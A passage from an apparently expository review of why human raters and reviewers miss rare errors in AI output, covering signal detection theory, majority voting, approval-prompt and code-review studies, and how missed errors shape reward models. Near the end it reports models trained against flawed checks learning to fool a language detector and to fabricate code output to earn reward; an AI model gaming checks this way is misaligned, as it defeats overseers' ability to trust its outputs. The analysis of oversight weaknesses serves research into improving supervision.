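With d' = 2 and an error rate of 2%, setting K = 10 raises the catch rate from 17% to 58%, and the false alarm rate from 0.16% to 3.6%. At K = 49, the extra weight on misses exactly offsets the rarity of errors, so the criterion returns to zero and the catch rate to 84%. The rater then flags about 1,550 correct answers for every 168 errors caught. At an error rate of 0.2%, the same catch rate requires K = 499.

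Another way to remove the incentive is to score raters on their catch rate minus their false alarm rate. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* shows that the best criterion is then zero at any error rate. As errors become rarer, each wrong answer counts more toward the score, because the catch rate is calculated only from wrong answers.

Comparisons avoid part of the problem because the rater has no default choice. If one of two answers is wrong, a rater with d' = 2 who rejects the more suspicious one will pick the correct answer 92% of the time, however rare errors are. But a rater who expects both answers to be correct may dismiss a slight suspicion and choose the one that reads better.

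People rarely adjust their criterion by the full amount that the formula gives for maximizing accuracy. In experiments on recognition memory, they tend to move it in the right direction but not far enough. The catch rates in the table are therefore probably too low for an attentive rater with d' = 2.

### Rare targets in the laboratory and the clinic

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner ran the founding experiment on rare targets in visual search. They asked non-experts to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, which were about as ambiguous as luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). False alarms also became less common when tools were rare, according to Wolfe's *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*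 (2016). A higher criterion for reporting a tool would produce this pattern, whereas a loss of sensitivity alone would tend to increase false alarms.

Experts show the same pattern. Wolfe's team added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of radiologists at a Boston hospital over many months. Since only three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have cancer, the additions hardly changed how rare cancer was. WBUR (2011) reported that the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers, but only 12% of them when they read the same 100 cases in one sitting.

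The two conditions also differed in setting, because reading test cases is unlike ordinary work. The cancers were fairly subtle, and Wolfe warned against treating 30% as a measure of the radiologists' performance. Even so, Wolfe suggested that perhaps half of the cancers missed in screening are missed because cancer is rare.

The best summary of the laboratory evidence is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's performance when targets appeared in 40% to 60% of displays with performance when they appeared in 1% to 30%. The criterion was much higher when targets were rare (g = −1.80, 95% CI −2.14 to −1.46). The effect size is negative because the researchers subtracted the low-prevalence criterion from the other one. Sensitivity showed no reliable change (g =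 0.13, CI −0.11 to 0.37).

An effect size of 1.80 is very large for psychology. It means the average shift was 1.8 times the standard deviation of participants' scores, so it cannot be inserted directly into the catch-rate formula. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The shift was larger when people learned after each display whether they had been right, and larger when the gap between the two prevalence levels was wider.

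The true average shift is probably smaller than 1.80. The larger, more precise studies had the smallest shifts, which can happen when journals publish small studies mainly if their results are striking. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Still, the 95% prediction interval for a new study runs from −3.50 to −0.10, so Caruso and colleagues expect a shift in the same direction even in studies with different designs.

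All of these comparisons came from visual search, where the target is somewhere in the picture, but a rater checking an answer may need knowledge that the text does not contain. None of them covered a prevalence below 1%, where a very good policy might operate.

Players of a baggage-screening game looked for 78 kinds of illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted 27% of these items, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognize, but the result suggests that people respond to how often they see each kind of target, as well as to how often they see any target. If so, a rater who often corrects bad arithmetic could still miss an invented citation because invented citations are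 rare.

### When rarity widens the definition of an error

In other experiments, people flagged things more readily as targets became rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed participants 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, blue dots became less common for some participants, who then began calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Participants who saw a steady proportion of blue dots did not change how they judged them.

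The effect persisted when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them to be. It also appeared in more complex judgments. In one study, participants judged 240 research proposals as if they sat on an ethics board, and they rejected more of the ambiguous ones when clearly unethical proposals became rare. This task is more like rating AI output than looking for tools, because the participants read text and applied a standard with no sharp boundary.

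*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that feedback changed the direction in which people's judgments shifted when blue dots became rare. Each participant did the same task once with feedback after every answer and once without it, and the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% without warning. After the drop, the 51 participants in the analysis became less likely to call a dot blue when they received feedback and more likely to when they didn't.

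Lyu and colleagues think people who got feedback were monitoring something different from people who didn't. People without feedback notice that they are pressing "blue" less often and may suspect that their standard has changed, so they start accepting borderline dots as blue. People with feedback see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, because there are many more chances to make one, and become more cautious about pressing "blue".

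A second experiment used rounded and bumpy shapes and had the same result with feedback. Without feedback, participants widened the definition only if they had not yet done the feedback version. Those who had done it kept their cautious criterion, so what people learn about how common targets are can influence their judgments after feedback stops.

If raters widened their definition of an error, they would catch more errors but raise many more false alarms. With d' = 2 and an error rate of 2%, a criterion of −0.5 gives a catch rate of 93% and a false alarm rate of 31%. In 10,000 answers, a rater would flag 187 wrong ones and about 3,020 correct ones, so only 6% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

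### What raters know about the error rate

Preference raters seldom learn whether a particular label was right, but they may not show the reversed shift seen in the people without feedback. In more realistic tasks, withholding feedback has usually removed the cautious shift without reversing it. Lyu and colleagues mention fingerprint examiners who became more cautious with feedback and shifted in neither direction without it. Caruso and colleagues describe similar results for spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells.

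But people can become cautious about reporting targets without feedback if they know that targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. After a practice period, the students received no feedback, but the experimenters told them before each block what share of the cells would be cancerous. When the share was 10%, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. By the formula, someone with d' = 2 who maximized accuracy would miss 54%. The students' d' may have been different, but people can miss this many without being careless.

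Feedback may therefore matter mainly because it reveals how rare targets are. Raters can also learn this by using the model themselves, seeing hundreds of good answers in a row, or receiving corrections on a few items with known answers. Radiologists similarly get only partial feedback but know that most scans are normal, and they missed more cancers when cancer was rare.

The type of error probably also affects which way raters drift. Whether an answer is rude, unhelpful or too long is a matter of degree, like the ethics of a research proposal, and a rater who sees fewer bad answers may start to object to milder faults. A wrong date is different because even a strict rater has to check it to know it is wrong. A rater could become pickier about tone while missing more factual errors, and the approval rate might hardly change. No experiment described here tested this combination directly.

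Voters on Chatbot Arena grew stricter while models in general were improving, which resembles concept change. But newcomers were stricter too, and they cannot have adjusted their standard by rating on the site. They might have adjusted it by using better chatbots elsewhere.

### Fatigue, early quitting and mind wandering

People tend to detect less the longer they monitor something, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. It differs from the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A rested rater can miss rare errors because their criterion for reporting an error is high, and a tired rater can miss even common ones. Both effects apply when a rater checks a very good policy, because the session is long and monotonous and errors are rare.

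The catch rate alone does not show whether a rater has become tired or more cautious about flagging errors. Suppose a rater starts with a sensitivity (d') of 2 and a criterion (c) of 0.5, catching 69% of errors and wrongly flagging 6.7% of correct answers. Later in the session, the catch rate is 50%. If the criterion has risen to 1, the false alarm rate falls to 2.3%. If sensitivity has fallen to 1 and the criterion is unchanged, the false alarm rate rises to 16%. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) recommends signal detection theory for studying the vigilance decrement. A break might restore lost sensitivity, but it would not give the rater any reason to expect more errors.

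People also miss rare targets because they stop looking sooner. Caruso and colleagues describe a model with two thresholds, one for how much evidence a person needs to call something a target and another for how long they search before giving up. When targets are rare, more searches end with nothing found, and people learn to give up earlier. Suppose an answer contains ten factual claims, one of them false, and a rater stops after checking five at random. Even a rater who recognizes every error they check would catch the false claim only 50% of the time.

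*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who almost always answer "absent" can develop a habit of pressing that key too quickly, which may explain some misses. Lyu and colleagues doubt that this habit explains much of the effect. Their participants missed even some of the clearest targets when they had learned that targets were rare, but not when they had started without feedback, although targets were equally rare in both cases.

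A newer explanation is that people miss rare targets because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analyzed data from 60 people who searched for a T among L shapes in 1,420 displays without feedback. A T appeared in 10% of displays for 27 participants and in 50% for the other 33. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about the search or about something else.

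The people with rare targets missed more of them, and everyone was less accurate when their minds had wandered. Once Dewis and colleagues accounted for mind wandering, prevalence added little to most of their predictions. They did not attribute the whole effect to mind wandering, partly because the best statistical models were often only slightly better than the others. They concluded that rare targets probably make people's minds wander and also have some direct effect on accuracy.

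One result fits this account poorly. On displays that contained a T, people with rare targets reported more mind wandering than people with common ones, but on displays without a T there was no clear difference. If rarity makes minds wander, the difference should appear on both, because nobody could know before a display appeared whether it would contain a T. Perhaps finding a T made people more likely to say they had been concentrating. In that case, some of the extra mind wandering reported by people with rare targets would be a result of missing targets, not the cause. The estimates are imprecise enough that the contrast might also be due to chance.

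If wandering attention causes most misses, a developer should be able to reduce them considerably by scheduling shorter rating sessions with more varied tasks. If the main cause is a higher criterion for flagging errors, raters need to expect more errors or have a stronger reason to avoid missing them.

### Why majority votes can miss more

Developers often collect several labels for the same item and take the majority, but this cancels out individual mistakes only if each person is right more often than not. Suppose three people independently judge a wrong answer and each has a chance q of catching the error. The majority catches it if all three do, which has probability q³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3q²(1 − q):

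majority catch rate = q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

When raters judge independently, a majority vote catches more errors than a single rater if each rater catches more than 50% of errors, and fewer if each catches less than 50%. If each rater catches 84% of errors, a majority of three catches 93% and a majority of seven catches about 99%. At an error rate of 2%, the accuracy-maximizing rater catches 17% of errors. A majority of three such raters catches 8%, and a majority of seven catches 2%.

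Epping and colleagues observed this reversal in the blood cell experiment. They repeatedly drew one, three, five or seven judgments of each image and took the majority. Larger groups missed fewer cancerous cells in most conditions, but they missed more when only 10% of the cells were cancerous. Individuals in that condition missed just over half of the cancerous cells (51.1%), so the formula predicts only a small increase, to 51.6% with three votes and 52.4% with seven. With seven votes, the developer would pay for six extra labels per image and get slightly worse data.

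The formula assumes that every error is equally hard to catch. Suppose instead that half the errors are easy and half are hard, and that 90% of raters catch each easy error but only 8% catch each hard one. The average catch rate is 49%, and a majority vote of seven raters would catch about 50% of errors. The vote would catch almost every easy error but almost none of the hard ones, so the labels would contain almost no information about the errors that developers most need help finding.

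When raters are too reluctant to flag errors, treating an answer as wrong if any rater flags it works better than requiring a majority. Suppose that seven raters each catch 17% of errors and wrongly flag 0.16% of correct answers. If they judge independently, at least one of them will flag 73% of the errors and about 1.1% of the correct answers. In 10,000 answers with 200 errors, they would find about 147 errors, many more than the 34 one rater would find, but they would also raise 110 false alarms and need 70,000 ratings. The rule would work badly if the raters' definition of an error had widened, because their false alarms would accumulate too.

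Real raters are unlikely to be fully independent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, and that having two people search together did not help. Only inserting short periods with frequent targets and feedback helped, and this also increased false alarms.

How much a separate second opinion helps depends on why the first person missed the error. *Errors in visual search* found that misses of clearly visible targets were almost entirely random, while more of the misses of hard-to-see targets were consistent. A second rater therefore has a good chance of noticing an obvious contradiction that the first one missed. But a false claim that looks plausible to one rater without specialist knowledge will probably look plausible to others without it.

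## How well people catch errors in AI output over a long session

In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, people who saw a dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for people who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The low overall catch rate is fairly certain, but the decline may be partly because the people who had long sessions differed from those who didn't. Reviewers of AI-written code also approve more of it as the months pass, though the code may have improved. Nobody seems to have published equivalent numbers for raters who compare chatbot answers.

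### One dangerous command per session

In Anthropic's August 2026 study, only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command planted in their session. The 95% confidence interval is 11.5% to 15.7%, so chance is unlikely to explain the low rate.

Some of the other 910 testers may have noticed the danger and approved anyway, since none of their own work was at risk. Data from real projects suggest that people also let harmful actions through when more is at stake. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a production database. This figure leaves out the harmful actions that users blocked, so it does not measure how often users catch them.

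Some of the planted commands also seem to have been harder to recognize than others. Anthropic gave the same 1,053 commands to its automatic check, which blocked 937 of them. Testers blocked 137 of those 937 (14.6%), but only 6 of the 116 that the check allowed (5.2%). If testers and the check had missed commands independently, testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116. Inattention therefore probably doesn't explain every miss.

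In ordinary use, a prompt may not give the user enough information to judge a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 user reports and found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A short command that runs a script looks routine whatever the script contains. This probably matters less in Anthropic's study, where the commands were meant to be clearly dangerous.

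Anthropic presented the 13.6% as evidence about typical users while promoting its automatic check. The testers' result is a poor guide to what someone who reviews every action carefully would catch, and Anthropic had conceded in an earlier article that the check is arguably a step back for such a person.

### Why testers did worse late in the session

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different groups of people. A tester could see the command after 50 prompts only if their session lasted that long. Anthropic does not report assigning session lengths at random, and the people who get through many prompts may be those who click quickly.

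Suppose careful testers block 30% of dangerous commands and hurried testers block 2%, and these rates stay constant throughout the session. If careful testers make up 54% of those who see a dangerous command early but only 11% of those who see one late, the overall block rate falls from 17% to 5% even though nobody has become less attentive.

Anthropic also does not report how many testers were in the late group. If there were 40, a rate of 5% would mean two people, and the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.6% to 17%. Harder commands are a less likely explanation, because the automatic check's block rate did not change with session length.

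If individual testers did get worse, they may have been tired or eager to finish, or they may have learned from 50 safe prompts that danger was rare (the low-prevalence effect). The false alarm rate would help distinguish these explanations, but Anthropic does not report it for the testers.

Whether people miss errors because they are tired or because they are hurrying matters for choosing a remedy, since shorter sessions would help only the tired ones. It matters less for the quality of the answers collected. If hurried people get through more prompts, they supply a large share of the answers even if they never tire.

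Experiments on judging text give mixed evidence of fatigue. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants judged whether news items were fake and whether AI had written them. Their accuracy on fake news fell from 71.2% over the first ten responses to 60.9% over responses 21 to 30, while their accuracy on AI authorship stayed near 56%. The researchers call the trend exploratory because they did not account for differences between participants or for people who dropped out.

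Judges in *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) showed no sign of fatigue. They picked the more human-seeming of two documents, and chose the one from the control group 45.9% of the time in the first third of a session, 45.7% in the middle and 46.0% at the end. But both stable results come from tasks in which people were close to guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose by getting tired. The decline appeared in the task that people could do reasonably well at the start.

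### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in Anthropic's first report and 97% in its second, but these rates do not by themselves show inattention. If 33 commands in a thousand deserve rejection and users catch 90% of them, they reject about 30 and approve 97%. They also approve 97% if 200 deserve rejection and they catch only 15%.

Better models or less careful reading probably explain the rise to 97%, rather than changes in who still saw the prompts. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. People who approve everything have the most reason to turn prompts off, and when they do, the approval rate among the remaining users should fall.

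People may sincerely approve a command without judging its quality. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these approval decisions, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A developer who used these approvals as training labels would treat them all as positive judgments of the commands.

Some users may supervise by interrupting the agent rather than approving each action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reposted by The Greek Courier, found that new users interrupted Claude in 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%. New users let about 20% of sessions run without approving each action, and experienced users let more run that way, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.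 Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking every step and intervene when something goes wrong. A low catch rate at approval prompts can therefore understate how much a person catches overall, although an interruption may come too late to prevent damage.

Users rejected 39% of plans, so they don't approve everything, but they may not be reading plans more carefully than commands, because a plan contains more to object to. Suppose users object to 3% of the steps in a plan, the same rate at which they reject commands. If their objections are independent and one is enough to reject the plan, they will reject 39% of 16-step plans. Users may also reject a plan simply to refine it, which takes little effort before the work has begun.

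People who scrutinize a plan may still adopt the agent's view of the problem. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports an October 2026 trial in which 50 specialists analyzed data with an AI coding agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

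Both options were defensible, so the specialists were not missing errors. They also recalled most of their decisions accurately afterward, which suggests they had been paying attention. Rest breaks may do little to help people resist an agent that argues just as well for a wrong option.

### Code reviewers who approve more over time

The closest field evidence on approval drift comes from code review. AI agents propose changes to public software projects on GitHub, and human reviewers approve them, request changes or just comment. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025, written by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such proposals.

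Between the first tenth of a reviewer's reviews and the last, approvals rose on average from 27.9% to 42.4%, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The remaining reviews contained comments but no verdict. Among reviews with a verdict, approvals rose from 71% to 88%. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments per review on specific lines of code.

Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust. The agents' proposals did not get smaller, so reviewers were not simply approving easier changes. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general either, since the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments.

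But agents writing better code could also explain all of this, since it would raise approvals for agents and not for humans, and leave reviewers with less to comment on. Approval was more closely associated with a reviewer's experience than with the calendar date, which is some evidence against a general improvement. However, experience and date increase together for any one reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate. Reviewers may also learn which tasks an agent does well and give it more of those. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

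*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviews, analyzed 10,104 comments and found no steady decline in vocabulary variety, technical detail or requests for specific action. The average comment was 17.6 words long at the start and 17.5 at the end. These results count against the simplest version of rubber-stamping, in which reviewers stop thinking about the code and write vaguer comments. They are less informative about the approvals that matter most, since a reviewer who approves without reading may leave no comment to analyze.

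The follow-up also found that changes in the approval rate predicted later changes in the technical detail of comments, with little sign of the reverse. Monitoring the wording of comments would therefore have given a project no early warning that approvals were rising.

### Three annotators over ten weeks

Labeling projects can last for weeks, but few publish enough detail to show how annotators' behavior changes. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception that covered 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. After training, three native speakers labeled each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate, working through seven batches between March and May.

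The annotators' agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, as measured by Randolph's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected from random labels. With five possible labels, these values mean that two annotators gave a tweet the same label about 94% of the time at first and 68% at the end.

The annotators also became more likely to give consecutive tweets the same label. Runs of identical labels averaged about 1.4 to 1.5 tweets during training and 1.7 to 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two annotators and weaker for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret it as a sign of "autopilot", in which people repeat a label without much thought.

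Longer runs can also arise if later batches contain more tweets of one kind. For labels in random order, the average run length is:

average run length = 1 / (1 − sum of the squared label shares)

The finished dataset is about 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive tweets, which gives an average run of 1.62 by chance. A batch that was 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would give 1.85 even if every label were carefully chosen. All three annotators saw the same tweets, so a change in the mix does not easily explain why only two of them showed a clear trend. But the change was small, from runs slightly shorter than the formula predicts to runs slightly longer.

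Timing predicted agreement better than anything else the researchers tested. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three annotators labeled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues think annotators working at the same time have a similar context and energy level. They also note that the later batches overlapped with tests and exam preparation, which probably spread the work over more days. The software hid the annotators' labels from one another, but any who worked side by side could have talked. If they did, some of the early agreement may have come from conversation, and the later decline would overstate how much less careful they became.

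Labeling speed was a poor warning sign in the Setswana project. The typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch. The largest speed-up came between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth, after speed had leveled off. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest monitoring whether people spend less time on reviews while approving at the same rate. A similar check on labeling time in the Setswana project would have raised an alarm while agreement was still stable and missed the later drop.

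The study had only three annotators, and it measured agreement because no correct labels existed. Annotators can agree on a wrong label or disagree about an ambiguous tweet. The most common disagreement was between negative and neutral, where the language is often ambiguous.

### Checking ten AI suggestions

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables of company greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong and could measure directly how often participants caught the errors.

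For some participants in the study by Beck and colleagues, the first three suggestions were all correct, and for the others all three were wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how many errors people caught or how many correct figures they rejected in the remaining seven suggestions, four of which were wrong. The researchers had expected the first impression to influence how people judged those seven.

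That is good evidence against a strong, lasting first impression, but a rater might see hundreds of good answers from an improved policy, not just three. A rater can learn little about the error rate from three answers, since an AI that is wrong 20% of the time will still get three in a row right 51% of the time.

Extra work made participants reject fewer figures. Those who had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms than those who only had to mark a figure as wrong, which is what a higher criterion for rejection would produce. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group.

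Preference raters who must justify every rejection in writing have a similar reason to approve. If a developer adds this requirement to improve the labels, raters may therefore let through some errors they would otherwise have caught.

A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. It may have been too small or too hard to win, or participants may already have been doing their best. Participants with more favorable attitudes toward AI missed more errors, but the researchers measured these attitudes rather than assigning them, so other differences between participants could explain the result.

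The type of error affected the catch rate much more than the task's design did. Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that they could notice only by understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. If a policy stops making simple mistakes first, the catch rate can fall even when raters are as careful as before.

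The experiment used only ten tables, and at least four of them were paired with a wrong figure, so it cannot show what happens when errors are rare or sessions are long. It does show that people can miss most errors of a certain kind within minutes of starting, when boredom is unlikely to be the reason.

### No published catch rates for preference raters

RLHF raters' preferences may also change over time for reasons unrelated to how rare errors are. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that raters under sustained strain, for example from distressing material, come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They describe how to test this but do not measure it.

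They argue that the possibility should be taken seriously because averaging would not remove the effect. Suppose 20% of labels come from raters in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing the validating answer by 15 percentage points. The average preference then shifts by 3 points, however many labels the developer collects. The same would be true if many raters became more reluctant to call an answer wrong.

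Raters who work under the same conditions may also make similar judgments, which reduces the information each additional rater adds. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. The 0.1 figure is illustrative, because nobody has measured this correlation for RLHF raters.

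Most public evidence of strain among data workers comes from content moderation and safety labeling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited, and that only companies hold the records needed to test whether raters' preferences change with exposure.

No published study appears to have tracked the share of errors that preference raters catch as the model they are rating improves. A convincing study would show the same raters errors of similar difficulty at each stage, along with enough correct answers to measure false alarms. It would also need a comparison group that sees errors at a constant rate, because raters may improve with practice, which could hide any decline caused by errors becoming rarer.

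## What the reward model and the policy learn from missed errors

Training on ratings removes the errors that raters catch and mostly leaves the ones they miss. Random mistakes in the ratings slow this process, but more data averages them out. More data doesn't correct the mistakes that raters share, because each new label repeats them. After a few rounds, most remaining errors are kinds that raters rarely notice, so raters catch a smaller share of them even if they are as careful as before.

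### How hard training pushes against an error

A rater approves a right answer with probability 1 − f, where f is the false alarm rate. The same rater approves a wrong answer with probability 1 − s, where s is the catch rate for that kind of error. If an approval earns a reward of 1 and a rejection earns 0, these probabilities are also the average rewards. The right answer's lead is:

(1 − f) − (1 − s) = s − f

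Suppose f, the rate at which raters reject right answers, is 2%. A right answer then gets an average reward of 0.98. If raters catch 80% of arithmetic slips, a slip gets 0.20, so the right answer leads by 0.78. If they catch only 10% of invented citations, an invented citation gets 0.90 and the lead is 0.08, about a tenth as large. The lead can also be negative. If raters reject a true but surprising statement 30% of the time and the popular misconception 10% of the time, the true statement's lead is −0.20 and training teaches the misconception.

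Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this lead does to a policy trained with GRPO, the algorithm that scores answers against others in their group. Their subject is automatic checks that make mistakes, but the mathematics also fits raters whose two rates stay constant. If p is the error rate on a prompt, it declines at this speed:

speed = η × (s − f) / σ × p² × (1 − p)²

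Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Errors eventually die out if s is greater than f, however noisy the rewards are, and take over if s is less than f. Rad and colleagues say noise changes the "rate" of learning but not its "fate". In their experiments with a small model writing Python code, learning changed direction where the formula predicts.

Because of the p² in the formula, the error rate falls much more slowly once errors are rare. With s at 80% and f at 2%, an error rate of 1% falls about 46 times as slowly as one of 10%. False alarms also slow progress more at this stage. With no false alarms, cutting an already small error rate by a factor of 100 takes about 10 times as much training as the policy has had so far, but with them it takes about 100 times as much. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore never reach the "fate" that the theory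 predicts.

### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Suppose raters prefer the better answer in a pair with probability P, and a share e of all labels then gets flipped at random. The better answer still wins with probability:

e + (1 − 2e) × P

If the better answer would win 80% of comparisons without label noise, and noise flips 30% of the labels, it wins 62% of the time. That is still a majority, so a reward model with enough data can learn the right order. When noise flips a fraction e of the labels, the better answer's lead over an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2e, and the number of labels needed grows by roughly 1/(1 − 2e)². The reward model therefore needs about 1.6 times as many labels at 10% noise, 4 times at 25% and 6 times at 30%.

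Experiments broadly indicate that reward models tolerate this kind of noise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the scaling trend that the theory predicts still appeared, with a slightly looser fit, when 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels differed from what a noise-free rater would have chosen. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced varying shares of the labels with random ones. The reward model scored 80.4% on a standard benchmark with a quarter of its labels random, 75.7% with half random, and 53.2%, close to guessing, with all of them random.

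Wu found similar tolerance after deliberately swapping labels in a public preference dataset, but also found that accuracy is a crude measure of the damage. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, yet it reversed which answer the model scored higher in 11% of pairs. Nearly as many of those reversals must have matched the test labels as contradicted them. The test labels were also unreliable, since participants in Wu's study agreed with only 56.1% of the dataset's labels.

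The pattern of the mistakes mattered more than their number. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart, the reward model lost nearly all its signal. Swapping the labels on the easiest 30% left most of the signal intact. Random flips leave most labels of every kind correct, but flipping all the close calls leaves no correct labels in that group to offset the wrong ones.

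Real preference data contains both sorts of mistake. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the human labels in the same dataset with those of eight strong reward models. At most three of the eight agreed with the human label in 26% of pairs, and none agreed in 7%. In a sample from that last group, three new annotators often sided with the models, and 64% of those cases were plain labeling mistakes. This method probably misses errors that raters and reward models both overlook, because their labels then agree. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that disagreement is typically higher on complex or ambiguous prompts, so treating label noise as uniform is unrealistic.

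Training against automatic checks gives the cleanest comparison of the two kinds of mistake, because researchers can decide exactly what a check misses. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimals. With a perfect check, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Moderate random noise delayed this progress but hardly changed the final result. Consistent false alarms had the same effect, even when the check rejected every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

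Consistent misses were much worse. When the check accepted wrong answers close to the truth, the models improved for a while and then stopped. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the models learned to write code-like text and make up its output. Accepting any answer with the word "Certainly" did less harm, since a model can add that word and still do the sum correctly.

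The share of errors that a check initially missed poorly predicted the outcome. A check that accepted answers that were slightly off in only one direction initially missed fewer errors than one that accepted them in both directions, but it led to worse results. The single lead, s − f, in Rad and colleagues' formula should therefore be used with care. A developer has to know s − f for each kind of error, and an average measured before training goes out of date as the policy shifts toward the errors that earn approval.

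*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) reports a compatible result for models that reward themselves. With total noise held equal, wrongly rewarding bad answers did much more harm than wrongly penalizing good ones. Noise that depended on the policy also did more harm than noise that didn't.

Some earlier claims that training tolerates noisy labels were too optimistic. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked a mathematics dataset whose answers were supposedly all wrong and found that at least 16% were right. After they removed the right answers, training on the remaining wrong ones gave 8% to 10% lower accuracy than training on correct answers. At 10% noise, accuracy was 1.5% lower, so moderate noise was still tolerable.

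Human mistakes did more damage in a second test. Zhu and Kang took 600 database questions with reference answers from a public training set and corrected the 372 that contained errors. Models trained on the uncorrected questions were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. A wrong reference answer distorts the policy's training in the same way every time the question comes up, so sampling more answers to that question doesn't help.

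### How a reward model scores errors it has rarely seen

Suppose 10,000 rated answers include 20 with the same kind of hidden error, and raters catch 10% of such errors. On average, they flag two of the 20. If raters also wrongly flag 2% of correct answers, any group of 20 correct answers has a 6% chance of getting two or more flags. If the other 9,980 answers also fall into groups of 20 that share some feature, about 30 of those groups will get two or more flags. A reward model cannot identify the group of errors from these labels.

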